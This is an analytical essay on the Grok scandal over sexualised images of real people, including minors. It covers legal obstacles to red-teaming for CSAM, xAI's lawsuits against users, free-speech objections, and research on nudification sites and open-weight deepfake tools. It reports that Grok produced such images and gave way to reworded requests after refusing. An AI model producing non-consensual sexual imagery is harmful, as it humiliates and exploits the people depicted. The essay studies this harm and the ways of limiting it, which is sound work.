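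Just Security answers that a legitimate use does not excuse a product if the harmful use is foreseeable and severe, and proportionate controls could reduce it. The article compares this to consumer products containing explosives, which nobody may sell just because explosives have good uses. The comparison seems too strong, because most edits to photographs are harmless and most uses of explosives at home would not be. The article also mentions models that can write malware or impersonate people. Almost any capable model has some use of that kind, so the argument depends mostly on which controls count as proportionate.

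So the objection succeeds against a demand for perfect filters, but it is a much weaker defence of Grok. In the Reuters count, Grok complied with roughly one request in five, so most attempts apparently failed. But those odds do little to hinder a user who can ask again.

### The legal obstacle to testing

The other objection is that US law restricts testing for CSAM, a problem no company can fix by itself. Developers look for weaknesses by red teaming, in which testers act like malicious users, try to get forbidden output, and then close the gaps they find. A tester who succeeds in generating CSAM has requested an illegal image and now possesses it. The law has no exception for research or testing, so testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", as Pfefferkorn told Landers and her colleagues.

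Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* presents a study based partly on 52 interviews with people such as teachers, platform staff and police officers. The study found that legal risk was hindering this kind of testing at mainstream AI developers. Pfefferkorn, one of the study's researchers, told Hendrix that individual employees did not want to go to prison for doing their jobs.

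Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse, has the same difficulty. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that his team depends on partners authorized to store and review such material. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, the engineers must wait for feedback from the partners. He said they would do more red teaming themselves if they knew which parts were legally risky.

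Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law protecting good-faith testers from prosecution. Because an offender could pose as a safety worker, she suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. DiResta and Szóka would also cover outside auditors. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a promise not to prosecute, much as it did in 2022 for good-faith security research, but a later administration could withdraw it. Arkansas has made an exception for testing in its own law, but this doesn't protect testers from the stricter federal law. According to Pfefferkorn, some people in Congress resist the safe harbour because they think it would help Big Tech, which they believe deserves punishment.

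Britain has moved further. In November 2025 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote that the law either blocked companies from testing what their models could produce or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). He proposed a defence for government-authorised testers, covering intimate images of adults as well as CSAM. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026), but the defence depends on further regulations. The children's charity NSPCC wanted the government to make testing compulsory (Digital Watch, *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, 2025).

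This legal obstacle excuses xAI only in part. It concerns images of minors, and most of the people Grok's users targeted were adults. The company could have tested the feature on photographs of consenting employees, and a failure there would have been good reason to doubt that the system would protect a teenager. The law has not stopped every rival from testing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that the company's own experts red team for child sexual exploitation material. xAI also hardly needed a test to discover the demand, given the public complaints of June 2025 and the warnings that former staff describe. Pfefferkorn does not treat the law as an excuse. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her New York Times article, in which she wrote that companies like xAI "can and should do more" to prevent such material.

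### Reasonable care

Both objections are much weaker if the provider must take reasonable care rather than guarantee that no harmful output gets through. CCDH proposes something close to this standard when it calls for companies to be liable if they "negligently design or deploy" products that foreseeably cause harm. A careful company could then let a harmful picture through without being at fault. The DSA's duty to assess risks and the states' complaints about missing filters also concern what the company did beforehand.

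*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger et al., 2026) examines how German criminal law could apply when a user generates CSAM. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed hypothetical cases separately, then settled their differences. They treat the user as the main offender and the person responsible for the model as a possible accomplice. A charge of aiding the offence is unlikely to succeed if that person has put state-of-the-art safeguards in place and reduced the risk to a tolerable level. Missing or outdated safeguards may show that the person knowingly accepted the risk.

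Two of their findings matter for a service like Grok. A provider that still controls its model must have up-to-date safeguards at the time of each request, so a filter that was good enough at launch may not be a year later. Terms of use that forbid CSAM do not protect the provider, and a prosecutor could use them as evidence that it foresaw the problem. However, the analysis covers only CSAM, and the offence requires intent, so someone who was merely careless would not be guilty. Civil negligence, which CCDH has in mind, requires the accuser to prove less.

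The obvious way to decide what is reasonable is to look at comparable firms. DiResta and Szóka recall that Google switched off Gemini's image generation when it produced historically absurd pictures, and left it off until engineers had fixed the problem. Companies' written commitments also help show what is reasonable. Meta, Microsoft and other companies adopted Thorn's Safety by Design principles in 2024, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Thorn's *Safety by Design Annual Progress Report* (2025) reports on what the signatories do.

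Comparing companies by how many failures they report would be a mistake. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* explains that a higher number may mean only that a company tested more thoroughly. An industry body has an interest in saying so, but the point is sound. A standard that punished high numbers would reward companies for testing less.

A more serious weakness is that a whole industry can be careless. If the law deters every developer from testing for CSAM, a company that does no testing is behaving like its peers. An outside benchmark would help. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to set benchmarks for preventing both CSAM and intimate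 images of adults. Under the bill, victims could sue a developer that lacked "sufficiently robust technical controls", with the option of $50,000 in fixed damages.

But the bill gives testers no immunity, so a developer would face lawsuits for weak controls and still risk prosecution for testing them. It also allows lawsuits only over sexual images of minors, which excludes most of the women whose photographs Grok altered.

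## The view that users answer for misuse and looser rules are legitimate

Under Warner's bill, a victim could make the developer pay. Grok's maker thinks whoever asked for the picture should pay instead, and in July 2026 it sued one of its own users to get a court to agree. Free-speech advocates also resist new legal duties for AI companies, but on independent grounds, because they worry about what governments would do with more power over speech.

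### The company's defence

X gave its first official response on 3 January 2026, after nearly a week of complaints. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), X's safety team did not apologise for what Grok could do and reminded users that they could lose their accounts and face legal consequences for prompting it for CSAM. Musk, quoted by DiResta and Szóka, said that anyone making illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content".

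This rule treats a request as an upload, which makes the user the author of whatever Grok produces. The X user DogeDesigner defended it by comparing Grok to a pen, which does not decide what its owner writes. Ars Technica replied that an image generator can give different results for the same request, and that the US Copyright Office refuses to register AI-generated works partly because people control so little of the outcome. That objection is fair, but it does little to excuse a user who wanted that kind of picture. Two parties can be responsible for the same picture, as in the German legal analysis of CSAM.

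Musk said in January that Grok's "operating principle" was to obey the laws of any given country or state, as Siddiqui and colleagues report. He said that within the law, adult fiction could go about as far as an R-rated film, and that the company would treat anything worse as a bug and fix it at once.

SpaceXSI goes further in its user terms, updated in October 2026, by disclaiming responsibility for both what users put in and what they get out. Users also agree that they are solely responsible for the effects of using the service, including "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place". This is probably boilerplate, but read literally, it makes customers the first line of defence, even though they cannot see or change any of the filters.

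The rules for users have at least become clearer. In January 2025 SpaceXSI, then still xAI, prohibited pornographic depictions of people and violations of their privacy, but its policy did not mention undressing anyone in a photograph, so a user could have thought it was acceptable to edit a photo to show someone in a bikini. The current policy makes clear that this is not allowed.

When Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, SpaceXSI issued a statement, which Rankin quotes. The company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated, and said explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place in Grok either. It also said that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that such people "should be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law". The tone was very different from January, when Musk had dismissed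 calls to restrain Grok as an attempt to suppress free speech, but the company still maintained that the product was sound and blamed the people who abused it. The two states allege that the fault lies in Grok's design.

Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with the company's explanation. Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) recounts that in early February, after the new restrictions, Reuters found Grok still generated sexualised images when users explicitly warned that the subjects did not consent. Those users were not tricking Grok, because they stated the lack of consent openly. The company also has a poor record of keeping its promise to fix bugs on discovery. X's safety staff had reportedly warned of this misuse long before December. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After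 xAI Pledge* reports that in June 2026 WIRED found Grok still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

### xAI's lawsuit against a user

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old man from South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested him in February, and he faces eight criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports xAI's allegation that, between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026, he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children to two accounts and had Grok turn them into sexual images and videos. xAI also alleges that he opened the accounts under false identities, and that Grok refused him on "numerous occasions" before his altered requests succeeded.

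xAI wants unspecified damages and a permanent ban on his using Grok, as Brittain (2026), in *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'*, reported. The more unusual demand rests on an indemnity clause in the terms of service. By accepting the terms, a user promises to cover the company's losses and legal fees if anyone makes a claim over what he generates. If one of Harwood's victims sued xAI, he would have to pay for the company's defence. The clause does not stop victims from suing xAI, because they never agreed to it. It would only move the bill afterwards, and few individuals could pay a bill of that size.

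xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" in the complaint, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. But a neutral tool does not refuse requests, and xAI relies on the refusals to show that it took care. The Next Web notes that the company does not deny Grok can make this material. Its case is that Grok tried not to and a determined user wore it down. If so, the refusals also count against xAI. A working check on the finished picture should have blocked it however he had worded the request, and a refused request to undress a child is a very good reason to lock an account the same day.

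The nearest precedent Tech Brew could find is a 2024 suit in which Microsoft accused a group of stealing access keys and hacking its image generator. Nobody has produced evidence that Harwood hacked anything, and he apparently used the product as an ordinary customer.

Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* comes from a writer who has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what they do online, yet it calls this suit very wrong. Musk had joined in the bikini trend with a picture of himself, and xAI's complaint left out the company's own part in building and promoting the feature. A reader replied that indemnity follows from the writer's position, which seems right, since if only the user is to blame, the user should bear the cost. The writer's discomfort suggests that few people believe only the user is to blame once the provider has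 promoted the misuse.

Another commenter, Corey Quinn, suspected that a defendant like Harwood would never answer the complaint. xAI could then win by default, without anyone arguing over whether such a clause binds a consumer. The company has since sued a second user, an Arkansas photographer it accuses of making sexual images of minors from his clients' pictures (gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026)).

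### Whether punishment deters

Holding users responsible protects people only if would-be abusers expect to be caught. In the Harwood complaint, xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that these had led to at least 244 arrests, or roughly one for every 300 reports. This ratio understates enforcement, because several reports can concern one person and investigations take months. Even so, a would-be abuser who read these figures would not conclude that arrest was likely.

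According to xAI, Harwood continued for more than six weeks after the warning of 3 January. His case is weak evidence that warnings fail, since people who were deterred would not appear in a complaint. But his alleged use of false names shows why anonymous users are hard to stop, because they can return within minutes of being suspended. Suspension would work better if a small number of repeat users did most of the damage.

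Police can identify an anonymous user if the provider hands over what it knows. In the class action against xAI, a plaintiff from Wyoming alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at age 11. She says xAI reported him but sent only the original, innocent photograph, then failed to respond when investigators asked for the generated images and the internet address that would have identified him quickly. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, xAI withheld evidence against an offender while calling for offenders to face the full force of the law.

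Musk's threat was also limited to illegal content. In much of the United States, it was far from clear that making a sexualised but clothed picture of an adult was illegal, so the threat did little to protect the largest group of victims.

Better filters seem to have done more. IBTimes UK reports that researchers told WIRED the filters introduced since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Users of deepfake forums complained about the tighter moderation, which is fairly good evidence that it was hindering the people it was meant to stop.

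### The free-speech case

*Did Grok break the law?*, by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, argues that anyone who wants new legislation should first ask whether existing law already covers the harm, and that it often does. Federal law prohibits knowingly making or sharing CSAM that involves actual children, with or without AI. Obscene material has no constitutional protection. Victims can sue for invasion of privacy, defamation, misuse of their likeness or the deliberate infliction of emotional distress. An AI company that knowingly and substantially helps someone make unlawful material may also face charges.

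FIRE argues that, beyond those limits, the First Amendment generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults, even when it is made with AI. Much offensive expression therefore stays legal. FIRE fears that treating every technical failure as a reason for new speech rules will give governments powers that are hard to take back. It would rather see public pressure, damage to reputation and the threat of lawsuits push xAI to fix its product.

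FIRE wants xAI to "improve safeguards, redesign systems, and limit misuse", but objects to the state ordering the company to do so. A provider that refused every request to undress a real person would satisfy FIRE. On this view, the first line of defence is desirable but voluntary, so its strength depends on the provider's incentives to maintain it.

Those incentives were mixed. Siddiqui and colleagues cite figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower showing that worldwide daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. Musk boasted that the app was at the top of the app charts. The figures don't show why people downloaded it, but a company with such growth might reasonably doubt that the scandal was hurting it. SpaceX's reserve for litigation losses suggests that lawsuits are a more serious threat.

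The weak point in FIRE's argument is that the existing remedies it lists are strong for children but much weaker for adults. Even a woman who has identified the stranger who generated a picture of her in a bikini must fit that synthetic picture into legal categories that courts developed for real photographs and false statements. If she would probably lose, the threat of a lawsuit gives xAI little reason to change anything.

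### Over-blocking and whose standards apply

Strict rules also block lawful work. A painter may need nudes, and a cartoonist may want to put a president in a ridiculous costume. Minnesota's May 2026 law against AI nudification is a good test of how serious this problem is. *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech* (Levy and Ortutay, 2026) reported that xAI sued in July to overturn the law.

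xAI called the law "vastly overinclusive" in its complaint, according to MLex's *xAI sues Minnesota over state law barring deepfake nude images* (2026). It could count pictures of shirtless men or harmless swimwear as violations, the company argued, as TechSpot notes. The penalty is up to $500,000 each time someone accesses, downloads or uses the technology, so 100,000 images could cost $50 billion. Mike Masnick, no admirer of Musk, thinks xAI has a point. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) he objects that the law is not even limited to images made without consent, and could cover someone who edits a photograph of herself and likes the result. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota had supported an earlier version of the bill, but it decided that the final one failed to balance free speech against the victims' need for a remedy.

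With penalties like these, a company will block far more than lawmakers intended. xAI told the court it would have to restrict image editing in the state, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that it did make changes. The judge still refused in September to suspend the law. He wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing nudified images, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). An appeals court has since put the law on hold (CBS News, *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*).

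Companies also over-block when no law requires it. DiResta and Szóka present Google's February 2024 pause on Gemini's images of people as an example of responsibility. The pictures that prompted it, such as those of Black and Asian Nazis, were silly but lawful, and the pause also denied ordinary portraits to every user who wanted one. Musk called Gemini's output "insane" and was among those demanding action, so he evidently did not think then that a provider should allow everything the law allows.

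Musk's view that each place's law should set the limits on speech has merit, because elected legislatures have a better claim to set them than a product team in California does. X applied this principle in January when it stopped Grok on X from generating pictures of real people in underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Obeying Minnesota's law while challenging it in court is also consistent with the principle.

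But law is a poor substitute for a content policy, because the First Amendment prevents American legislatures from banning many things that a decent company would still decline to make. Musk's critics were largely asking him to apply X's own rules to his chatbot, not to adopt an outsider's taste. DiResta and Szóka point out that those rules already banned content that "sexually objectifies an individual without their consent".

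### Real people who did not consent

The defence of lawful adult content does not cover real people who never agreed, and the best evidence is the company's own statements. Musk's R-rated standard applied to imaginary adults, and SpaceXSI's usage policy prohibits sexualising real ones. American courts have mostly taken a similar view. DiResta and Szóka report that six state supreme courts have upheld laws against non-consensual pornography, partly because those laws require knowledge or intent and make exceptions for matters of public concern, which can protect the cartoonist. The US Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the question.

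SpaceXSI's position is less clear in court. Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, is suing it in London over sexualised images that users made of her. In its written defence of October 2026, the company says it removed those that broke its terms, including a video depicting preparations for an assault on her. It defends leaving others online on the grounds that sensible viewers would see that they were "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so she could have no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. This argument treats pictures of a real woman largely as fiction. A man can use such a picture to humiliate an MP even if nobody believes it, so the argument would work only if the harm lay in fooling people.

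The company also argues that it did not breach her data protection rights, in part because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". Asato replies that SpaceXSI admits to having rewritten users' requests and added graphic details of its own, and then published the results from an account it controls. If she is right about the rewriting, the comparison with a pen is factually wrong. She wants the court to order permanent technical measures that prevent Grok from making manipulated images of her, but SpaceXSI says she is not entitled to such measures.

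## The view that similar tools are too easy to build for one provider's restraint to matter

If Asato wins her court order, Grok will have to stop making pictures of her, but anyone who wants one can go to another tool. On a third view of the Grok case, this makes the dispute over Grok's filters fairly unimportant. Fabian Offert, the visual AI researcher, made part of the point in 2024 when he noted that unrestricted image models already existed before X offered one. Spelled out, the argument is:

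1. People can build, download or rent something comparable to Grok's image tools for little money.
2. If Grok refuses, people who want harmful pictures will use those tools instead.
3. So a large provider's safeguards prevent little harm, and effort should go into criminal law, payment companies, web hosts and support for victims.

The tools are certainly easy to find. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, from the digital deception publication Indicator, reports that in 2023 general-purpose models made it possible to target any woman using one photograph and an internet connection.

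But creating a tool "comparable" to Grok could mean training a leading model, building a chatbot around one, running a model at home, or reaching hundreds of millions of people. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and an abuser has to do only some of them.

### Training a leading model

Training an image model that competes with the best takes specialist staff and a lot of computing power, so few organisations do it. But abusers can use such a model without training it if one developer lets people download it. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a closed service, with filters on the training data, the requests and the pictures. Four months later Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, and users could easily switch off its filter for sexual images.

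Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anybody used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make intimate pictures of particular people, whereas versions of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for it. This comparison supports both sides, because OpenAI's safeguards apparently kept its own product out of the abuse, but within months people were making such pictures with a competitor's model.

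Video seems to be going the same way. Kamachee and colleagues searched three general and three sexual Reddit forums for ten popular open-weight video models. Two model families, Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, made up about 86 percent of the hits on the sexual forums and 40 percent on the general ones. Search hits are a rough measure, and they don't show how much of the sexual material depicts real people, but they suggest that supply depends on a handful of developers. Some developers restrict what they release, but one capable model without restrictions is enough to keep up the supply, because nobody can recall copies of it.

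### Assembling a competitive chatbot

Musk announced xAI in July 2023, and the company announced Grok less than four months later. Most startups do not have a founder as rich as Musk, but the speed suggests that a well-funded newcomer can build a chatbot in months.

X added image generation to Grok even more quickly in August 2024, through a single deal for a model from Black Forest Labs. The small startup had released that model family, Flux, within the previous two weeks.

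The same deal shows that a company can buy an image model without buying safeguards. Since Black Forest Labs relied on users to obey its rules, X largely decided what Grok would refuse. Another company with an audience could have bought the same model and added stricter filters. Grok's weak filters are therefore not excused by the ease of buying a model, although that ease does explain how Grok got its image tool so quickly.

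Small nudification sites also buy access to models. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular, easy-to-find sites in July 2024. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not upload anyone's photograph, so their results describe what the sites advertised, not how well the tools worked. Five sites sold other sites access to their models for between $20 and $299, so somebody can open a nudification site without training or running a model. Many of the sites said they had built on open-source models.

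Customers also paid little. A picture cost an average of 31 cents on the cheapest paid plans, and 6 cents at the cheapest site. Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women, and only half mentioned that the user needed the person's consent. Williams analysed 29 undressing apps in 2025 and found that their features, marketing and ways of making money all encouraged people to create such images, according to a summary by Fontana and colleagues. Because these providers sell the undressing of people, they have no first line of defence to weaken.

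### Running an open-weight model at home

An abuser also doesn't need an AI provider. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai, a site where people share image models, that their makers had tagged as depicting a celebrity. Users downloaded them about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Most were small add-ons that teach a general image model to draw one person. The makers used the tag loosely, since one person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Someone could make such an add-on with as few as 20 photographs and a consumer-grade computer.

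The download counts do not measure how many pictures people made, and many of those pictures may have been harmless. Only 14.5 percent of the models carried the tag "sexy", though Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people, so makers had a reason to avoid the tag. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at about 2,000 models of identifiable people and found that 96 percent depicted women.

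Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44 percent of the Flux add-ons on Civitai depicted identifiable people. This is about the best evidence that comparable tools are freely available, because people at home were downloading models from the same family X had just adopted for Grok.

By early 2026 abusers needed only one photograph of someone, rather than 20, to make an AI image or video of them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where people request and trade sexual images of real people. Their automated detectors identified 24,105 AI-made items, a third of them videos. Stable Diffusion models accounted for about 42 percent of the fully synthetic images and Wan for about 67 percent of the videos. Cui and colleagues left out pictures in which only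 the clothing had changed, because their software could not reliably trace those to a model.

The quality of the results varies. Most of the videos on the board lasted five to eight seconds. Kamachee and colleagues thought a small fraction of the sexual video deepfakes they had seen online were impossible to tell from real footage. Open-weight tools in late 2026 are at least this capable, because people keep the models they have downloaded and developers continue to release better ones.

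The change in who appears in the pictures is more worrying than their quality. About 56 percent of the items on the 4chan board depicted non-celebrities, compared with under 5 percent in earlier research on a dedicated deepfake site. Some of the difference arises because the older site's rules allowed only celebrities. But three-quarters of the requests on 4chan were for non-celebrities, which suggests that many users want pictures of people they know.

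Running a model at home is still harder than the argument assumes. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests, mostly from people who lacked the skill to make the pictures themselves, and could match only 22.6 percent of them to a result. The true share is probably higher, since the matching relied on face recognition and missed unclear faces. Even so, thousands of people asked strangers for help and apparently did not get it. They would not have needed to ask if they could easily make the pictures at home. Just 61 named users posted about a fifth of all the items, and one of them posted 780.

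*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found a similar divide between skilled and unskilled users. It covers 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025. 4chan users shared models and instructions for running them, while the Reddit forums were full of promotion for ready-made apps and linked to 54 of them. The model mentioned most often on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit. Newcomers could learn, but many had help. Experienced users who taught others were linked to 56 percent of the cases in which a newcomer began making images.

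People can also hire freelancers. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 listings for AI sexual content on the freelance site Fiverr, about 83 percent of which offered features that make deepfakes possible.

None of these routes is difficult for someone who has decided to take it. But each requires some learning, a payment or a wait, and is a more deliberate act than replying to a stranger's post on X.

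### Reaching hundreds of millions of people

The dedicated tools have a large audience. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies online harms, identified 181 websites where people could upload a photograph of a real person and get a sexualised version. Together, the sites had about 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the largest had just over 9 million.

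The 181 nudification sites had a combined audience of 40 million, about a third of Grok's 117 million monthly users, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Most Grok users never asked it to undress anybody, whereas people presumably visit a nudification site for that purpose. The sites' total also counts some people more than once, because they visited several sites. Even so, the audience is large enough that anyone who treats Grok as the main source of these pictures has to account for it.

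The traffic is very uneven, however. An earlier survey, ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*, covered 31 sites, whose traffic in May 2025 ranged from 375 visits to almost 4 million. The operator of the site with 375 visits had overcome every technical obstacle but had almost no users, so building the tool was evidently easier than attracting people to it.

Successful sites get many of their visitors through larger companies' services. The ten biggest sites received 161 million visits in three months. About half came from people who went straight to the address, a quarter from search engines and 16 percent from links on other sites. Social media supplied 5.8 million visits, less than 4 percent of the total, and X was the second-largest social media source after YouTube. ISD also found more than 600 copies of an advertisement for nudification tools that ran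 on Facebook and Instagram in Britain between April and July 2025, despite Meta's rules against promoting such tools.

Small developers can apparently reach hundreds of millions of people through app stores, which is the strongest evidence against the view that reach is still a serious barrier. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a January 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. Together, the apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times.

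But the figure counts all downloads of apps that could undress someone, and some of those apps were probably general photo editors that most people used for other things. Small tools also usually depend on a large company to reach users, whereas Grok had X. The developers of these apps relied on Apple's and Google's stores, and both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. When ISD searched the stores in March 2026, nudification apps were still easy to find, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up.

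### Law, payments and hosting

On this view, effort belongs elsewhere, and there are many other places to act. Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind these images. Their map has 11 categories in five roles: making the images, distributing them, helping people discover the tools, supplying infrastructure and handling payments. Some of these services are highly concentrated in a few companies. In an audit they cite, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of 85 nudification sites, and 53 of the sites let users sign in with a Google account.

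Of the 63 American state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly targeted companies or others who supply the technology. The rest dealt with individuals who make, request or share the pictures. Minnesota has since added a law against nudification tools. People who want more effort aimed at suppliers therefore have a good case.

Proponents of this view have a weaker case for expecting less from providers, because hosts and payment companies are replaceable too. Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025, and 404 Media later found that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another host. Cui and colleagues traced explicitly sexual models through an archive and found that 63 percent had disappeared from their original host at least once, but people could still download them.

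Payment companies face the same difficulty. Seventeen of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues examined accepted cryptocurrency, and some offered a discount for using it. ISD looked closely at 28 sites and found that payment pages resembling an ordinary card checkout often converted the money into cryptocurrency, which may bypass the bank's checks.

The evidence on law is weaker. In spring 2025, a major deepfake site closed within about a week of the US House of Representatives passing the Take It Down Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) compared the 4chan request board with a weighted blend of other boards, used to estimate what would have happened without these events. Posts on the request board rose above the blend and kept rising through May. This is a weak test of the law because it was not yet in force and the site's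 closure alone could explain the rise. With so few boards to compare, the result also had a one in ten chance of arising by luck. Still, it gives no sign that the prospect of a law deterred anyone.

If the existence of similar tools were a good reason for xAI not to use filters, it would also be a good reason for Civitai not to ban models and for banks not to refuse payments. Few people who hold this view would accept that. Medeiros and colleagues treat Civitai's ban as evidence that a host can act effectively. A ban can be effective even if some models move to other sites, because newcomers then have more trouble finding them.

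Another flaw in the argument is that it treats all effort as coming from a single budget. xAI pays for its own filters, while governments and charities mostly pay for police work and support for victims. Weakening a filter therefore frees no money for a helpline and probably gives it more work.

### Why easy supply can make restraint more valuable

The fact that people can get harmful pictures elsewhere does not mean that refusing prevents little, because some people will turn to another tool when Grok refuses and others will give up. Harm that moves from one tool to another is called displacement. If a provider would otherwise have made *N* harmful pictures, and a share *d* of them would appear anyway through other tools, its refusal prevents *N* × (1 − *d*) pictures.

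The campaign group estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks. If, for illustration, people would have made 90 percent of them with other tools, refusing would still have prevented about 300,000. A nudification site with 375 visits a month could refuse everyone and prevent almost none. The value of restraint therefore depends heavily on the provider's size, and similar tools eliminate that value only if practically everyone switches to them.

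Easily built alternatives arguably make restraint by the largest providers more valuable. Before Stable Diffusion, a developer could limit this kind of abuse by keeping a good model closed. Now that anyone can download one, a closed model protects far fewer people. A large provider still controls how many people come across the tool without looking for it, and how easy it is for them to try it once. As the other barriers fall, more of the remaining protection depends on how many people the tool reaches.

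Cost was one of the small obstacles Grok removed. All 20 sites in the study by Gibson and colleagues were commercial, and the eight that offered a free nudified picture blurred it or covered it with a large watermark until the customer paid. Grok's image features on X were free in December 2025, so someone who would not have paid an unknown website in cryptocurrency could try Grok on impulse.

Grok also supplied an audience, since the @Grok account replied in public. ISD studied requests and online discussions and found that public humiliation was a common motive. A picture that stays on a man's own computer does not achieve that, and hardly any of the other tools that could produce a comparable image could also deliver it publicly.

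Kamachee and colleagues conclude from their research on safeguards that making misuse harder reduces harm even when it cannot prevent all of it. They were writing about open-weight models, whose users can remove many of the protections. The point should apply more strongly to Grok, because its users cannot remove a filter that runs on the company's servers.

Laws are also easier to enforce against large providers. Since July 2025 Britain has required sites that host pornography to check users' ages properly. Of the 163 nudification sites that ISD found accessible from Britain in April 2026, two did so. Anonymous operators can generally ignore a regulator for longer than a company with offices, customers and shareholders can. So even with a purely legal approach, much of the work would probably be done through large companies, including the ones that make the models.

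Restraint at Grok would still not have protected many victims, including the classmates and colleagues whose photographs people posted on 4chan, or stopped an abuser who was willing to learn, pay or wait. The sceptical view is largely right about determined abusers, and it is a good reason not to expect too much of any one company's filters. It is much less convincing about people who used Grok because it was free, was already in the app they were using and posted its replies publicly.

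## Did Grok add to the harm or replace other tools?

If most of the people who used Grok this way would otherwise have gone to a nudification site, the many pictures made that winter exposed existing abuse to the public but added little to it. If most would not otherwise have made such pictures, the abuse was largely new. Several groups counted what Grok produced, but they counted different things.

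### The counts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) based its estimate of three million on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI tool, CCDH classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up from the sample gives estimates of 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that probably showed children.

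Sampling error would shift the larger number by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on 101 pictures, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in guessing ages could add to that uncertainty.

CCDH defined sexualized images broadly enough to include an ordinary beach picture. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the definition covered photorealistic pictures of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. CCDH also did not look at the requests, so its total includes both altered photographs of real people and pictures of people Grok invented. Three million is therefore closer to an upper limit on the non-consensual pictures Grok posted publicly than to a count of them.

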